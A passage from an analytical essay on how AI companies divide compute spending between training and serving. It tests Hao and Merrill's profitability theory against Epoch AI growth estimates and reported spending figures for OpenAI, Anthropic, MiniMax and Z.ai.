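Hao and Merrill compared the theory with Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grows 5-fold a year, FLOP per dollar 1.37-fold and the efficiency of training methods 3-fold. At γ = 0, which they consider a reasonable default, the theory allows training compute to grow at most 3 × 1.37 = 4.1-fold a year, so they concluded that it is growing faster than is profitable. The 5-fold growth is profitable only if γ is about −0.77 or lower. In the most favourable case, γ = −1, their formula allows about 8.6-fold growth, although they report 7.59.

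The comparison has two flaws. First, the 5-fold growth is in FLOP, while the theory's limits apply to dollars. FLOP per dollar rose about 1.37-fold a year, so spending grew only about 3.65-fold a year, below the limit of 4.1. Second, the limits are loose, as Hao and Merrill suspect. Solving the model directly for large E shows that at γ = 0, the best training budget grows only with the logarithm of quality, so it should hardly grow. At γ = −1, it should stay at about 30% of revenue, so it would grow about 5.5-fold a year.

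These two corrections nearly cancel, so 3.65-fold growth is profitable if γ is below about −0.82, close to the original figure. Current growth therefore makes sense in this theory only if customers will pay almost in proportion to quality. If chips stopped improving, even γ = −1 would justify only 4.8-fold growth.

The theory assumes a monopoly, free training data and no help from AI in developing its successors. Competition would probably lower prices and the profit from a better model, but a company might also have to keep training to avoid losing its customers. Faster AI research would make further investment more valuable. Current losses don't show what the best split is. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, during which its revenue grew by about 50%. Much of the company's spending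 is meant to bring in revenue later.

### Training once and deploying many copies

Every human worker needs training, but a company can train a model once and run as many copies as it has chips for. Epoch AI argues that this gives increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs more than doubles output.

The argument needs two assumptions. With a fixed model, twice the inference compute runs twice as many copies and produces twice the output. The exchange rate s is also constant, so raising training compute by a factor of x cuts the inference compute needed for the same output by a factor of x^s. Together they imply that

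output ∝ I × T^s

Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10²⁶ for inference. At a one-for-one rate, doubling only the inference compute doubles the output, but doubling both quadruples it. At the rate for Hex, doubling both multiplies output by 4.5. The one-for-one result matches the query-volume calculation, in which 100 times more answers took only ten times more total compute.

The company doesn't need an unlimited trade-off, because training and inference grow together and their ratio can stay the same. But the returns can't increase forever. At some point, more training stops improving performance on a given task, and no system can produce a token with less than about one FLOP. The price of output may also fall as the company produces more, so revenue can grow more slowly than output.

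Epoch AI also considers an economy in which AI systems make the chips they run on. Each doubling of the chip stock would then multiply its growth rate by 2^s, and growth would keep accelerating. The calculation assumes that chips never wear out, all output goes into new chips and nothing else limits production, so it illustrates the effect of increasing returns and is not a forecast.

Today, increasing returns favour the company with the most customers, because it can spread the cost of training a better model over more queries. This partly supports Hao and Merrill's assumption of a monopoly.

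### What companies spend

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, but estimates and stock-market filings give some evidence. AIgazine reports Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, which excludes the computers Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models. Epoch AI also compiled figures for Anthropic and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of each research budget went into the final runs that produced released models, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

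| Company | Research and training compute | Final runs | Serving | Training's share with all research | With final runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $0.48 billion | $2 billion | 71% | 19% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | unknown | $2.7 billion | 60% | unknown |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | about $32 million | $38 million | 79% | 46% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | about $23 million | $9 million | 95% | 71% |

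(Denain and Wu calculated their shares over twelve months, while the spending in the table covers nine months for MiniMax and six for Z.ai, so the dollar amounts for final runs are rough.)

Whether companies spent more on training or on serving depends on what counts as training. If all research counts, every company spent more on training. If only final runs count, OpenAI spent four times as much on serving as on training, MiniMax spent about the same on each, and Z.ai still spent more on training. The weaker form of Epoch AI's prediction, that the two amounts are within a factor of ten of each other, holds in every case except Z.ai with all research included.

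The data have wide margins of error. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of company projections. For MiniMax, 40% of the estimated spending on final runs went to a single video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

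### Whether experiments count as training

Experiments should count as training spending if they have to grow along with the final run. If every dollar of final training requires nine dollars of smaller-scale tests, each extra dollar of final training raises total spending by ten dollars, and the equal-spending rule should apply to the whole research budget. If a company would run the same experiments whatever the size of its next model, they are a fixed cost and do not affect how it should divide the rest of its budget between final training and serving.

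Experiments can also reduce the compute needed for final training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the compute for its new flagship model's final training run fell. Better methods for training models to reason had allowed OpenAI to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the compute in the main training run. OpenAI lacked the time and compute to work out how to apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

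In that case, experiments are a third input with their own exchange rate. If 1% more experimentation saves e% of inference at equal quality, the cheapest plan spends e times as much on experiments as on serving. OpenAI's 2024 spending was the cheapest plan only if e was about 2.25 and 1% more final training saved just 0.24% of inference. The second figure is far below the measured rates, which are mostly between 0.5 and 2. Either OpenAI spent too little on final runs by this rule, or part of its experimental budget was a cost of making larger runs possible.

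Growth further complicates the comparison, because a company pays to train a model before the model has any users. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page estimates that compute spending grows 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. If a company growing 4-fold a year spends equally on training and serving over each model's life, and training comes six months earlier on average, its accounts for any one year will show twice as much spending on training as on serving. Anthropic's ratio of training to serving spending in 2025 was about 1.5 with all research included, which is close to parity after this adjustment.

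Totals for 2026 are much larger. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute during the year, triple the amount in 2025, according to Epoch AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's expense for the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. Neither total separates training from serving, but Anthropic's revenue helps limit the possible split. If serving had still cost 60% of revenue, as it did in 2025, it would have come to $9.8 billion, more than the entire compute expense, so that percentage must have fallen. Serving would account for half of Anthropic's compute spending if it fell to 27% of revenue, and nearly three quarters if it fell only to 40%.
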